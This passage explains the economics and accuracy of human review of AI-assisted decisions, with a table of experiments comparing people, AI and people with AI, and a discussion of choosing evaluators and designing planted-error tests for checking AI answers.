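The clinic saves most by reviewing all 200 of the intermediates' cases first and spending the remaining 100 reviews on novices, even though the AI misleads novices most often and they make the most mistakes. This saves $3,120 a week, compared with $2,160 if the clinic reviews only novices. Reviewing the intermediates first saves more only if their errors cost more than 1.8 times as much as the novices'.

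Second reviewers can also replace right decisions with wrong ones. The average saving from a review is therefore

cost of an error × (error rate × share of errors corrected − share of right decisions × share wrongly overturned).

If second reviewers wrongly overturn 2% of correct decisions, the savings fall to $5.44 per review for novices and $6.48 for intermediates. Each review of an expert's decision loses the clinic $13.40 on average. The reviewers correct 0.6 of the experts' errors per 100 cases but introduce about 1.9 new ones.

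Reviewing only the cases where someone changed an answer after seeing the AI's advice finds more mistakes than random checking for some people and fewer for others. In the hotel-review example, the user who made 12 switches, nine of them harmful, was wrong on 75% of the reviews where she switched and 46% overall. In the version where she made 31 switches, only three of them harmful, she was wrong on about 10% of the switched reviews and 15% overall, so a supervisor would have found more mistakes by checking at random.

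### When the AI is better than every reviewer

The second reviewers harmed the experts' work because they too often overturned good decisions. People who oversee an AI that is more accurate than they are face the same problem.

If an expert is right on 85% of two-choice cases, an AI is right on 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 18.5 of every 100 cases. The expert will be right in only 4.25 of those, or 23%. The novice who was right on 60 of 100 hotel reviews did slightly better against her weaker AI, and was right in 27% of their disagreements. The expert is therefore in about the same position with this AI as the novice was with hers, and should defer to it when she has nothing else to go on.

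Several of the experiments already put people in this position. The table compares their accuracy, with and without AI, with the AI's own.

| Participants | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard's doctors | 50% | 70% | 58% |
| Lay people judging moles (Xu and colleagues) | 70% | 83% | 76% |
| Doctors naming skin diseases (Xu and colleagues) | 12% | 79% | 33% |
| Novices judging praise (Chen and colleagues) | 71% | 80% | 75% |
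| Tutors judging praise (Chen and colleagues) | 70% | 80% | 71% |
| Quiz teams (Gor and colleagues) | 43% | 59% | 82% |

In five of the six rows, people improved but would have done better by copying the AI. Professional training didn't close the gap, since the tutors gained less from the AI than the novices did.

The quiz teams were the exception. They had two AI teammates, so they could tell that at least one was wrong when the two disagreed, and they often knew the answers to questions that an AI got wrong. The second AI was less useful when it repeated the team's own mistake.

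More skilled people aren't necessarily better at judging when to follow an AI that outperforms them. In Caplin and colleagues' photograph experiment, the AI did better than almost every participant. High-ability participants were no more selective than low-ability ones in following it, but people who knew their own accuracy well gained more from it. Among the quiz teams, those with intermediate skill seemed to balance overreliance and underreliance best.

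This suggests choosing evaluators for their calibration and their record of telling right AI answers from wrong ones, as well as for their skill. However, experts could have recognized many of the AI's mistakes in these experiments. An AI far ahead of every expert might make mistakes that none of them can see, and a reviewer's good record with weaker models would then be poor evidence of how well they could judge its answers.

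An evaluator who is weaker than the AI can still be useful if she doesn't have the final word. Suppose she does have it, and she rejects 60% of the AI's wrong answers and 3% of its right ones, always correcting the wrong answers she rejects. If the AI is right 80% of the time, she fixes 12 errors in every 100 answers and introduces 2.4. If it is right 98% of the time, she fixes 1.2 and introduces 2.9, so her changes make the answers less accurate overall, even though her skill is the same.

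Yet 29% of the answers she rejects in the second case are wrong, compared with 2% of all answers. Her objections are therefore a good way to choose which answers get a slower and more expensive check, such as a laboratory test or an independent attempt at the problem. The organization would find 60% of the errors by checking only about four answers in every 100.

Tests that ask people to find planted errors are harder to build when nobody can solve the problems unaided. Test writers can start with a confirmed answer, such as a mathematical proof that software has checked, and change one step. Someone who could never have found the proof may still find the false step, so the test can identify good checkers who would do badly on an ordinary exam. Altered steps may be easier to spot than an AI's own mistakes, though, so the test should also include real AI errors that people discovered later.
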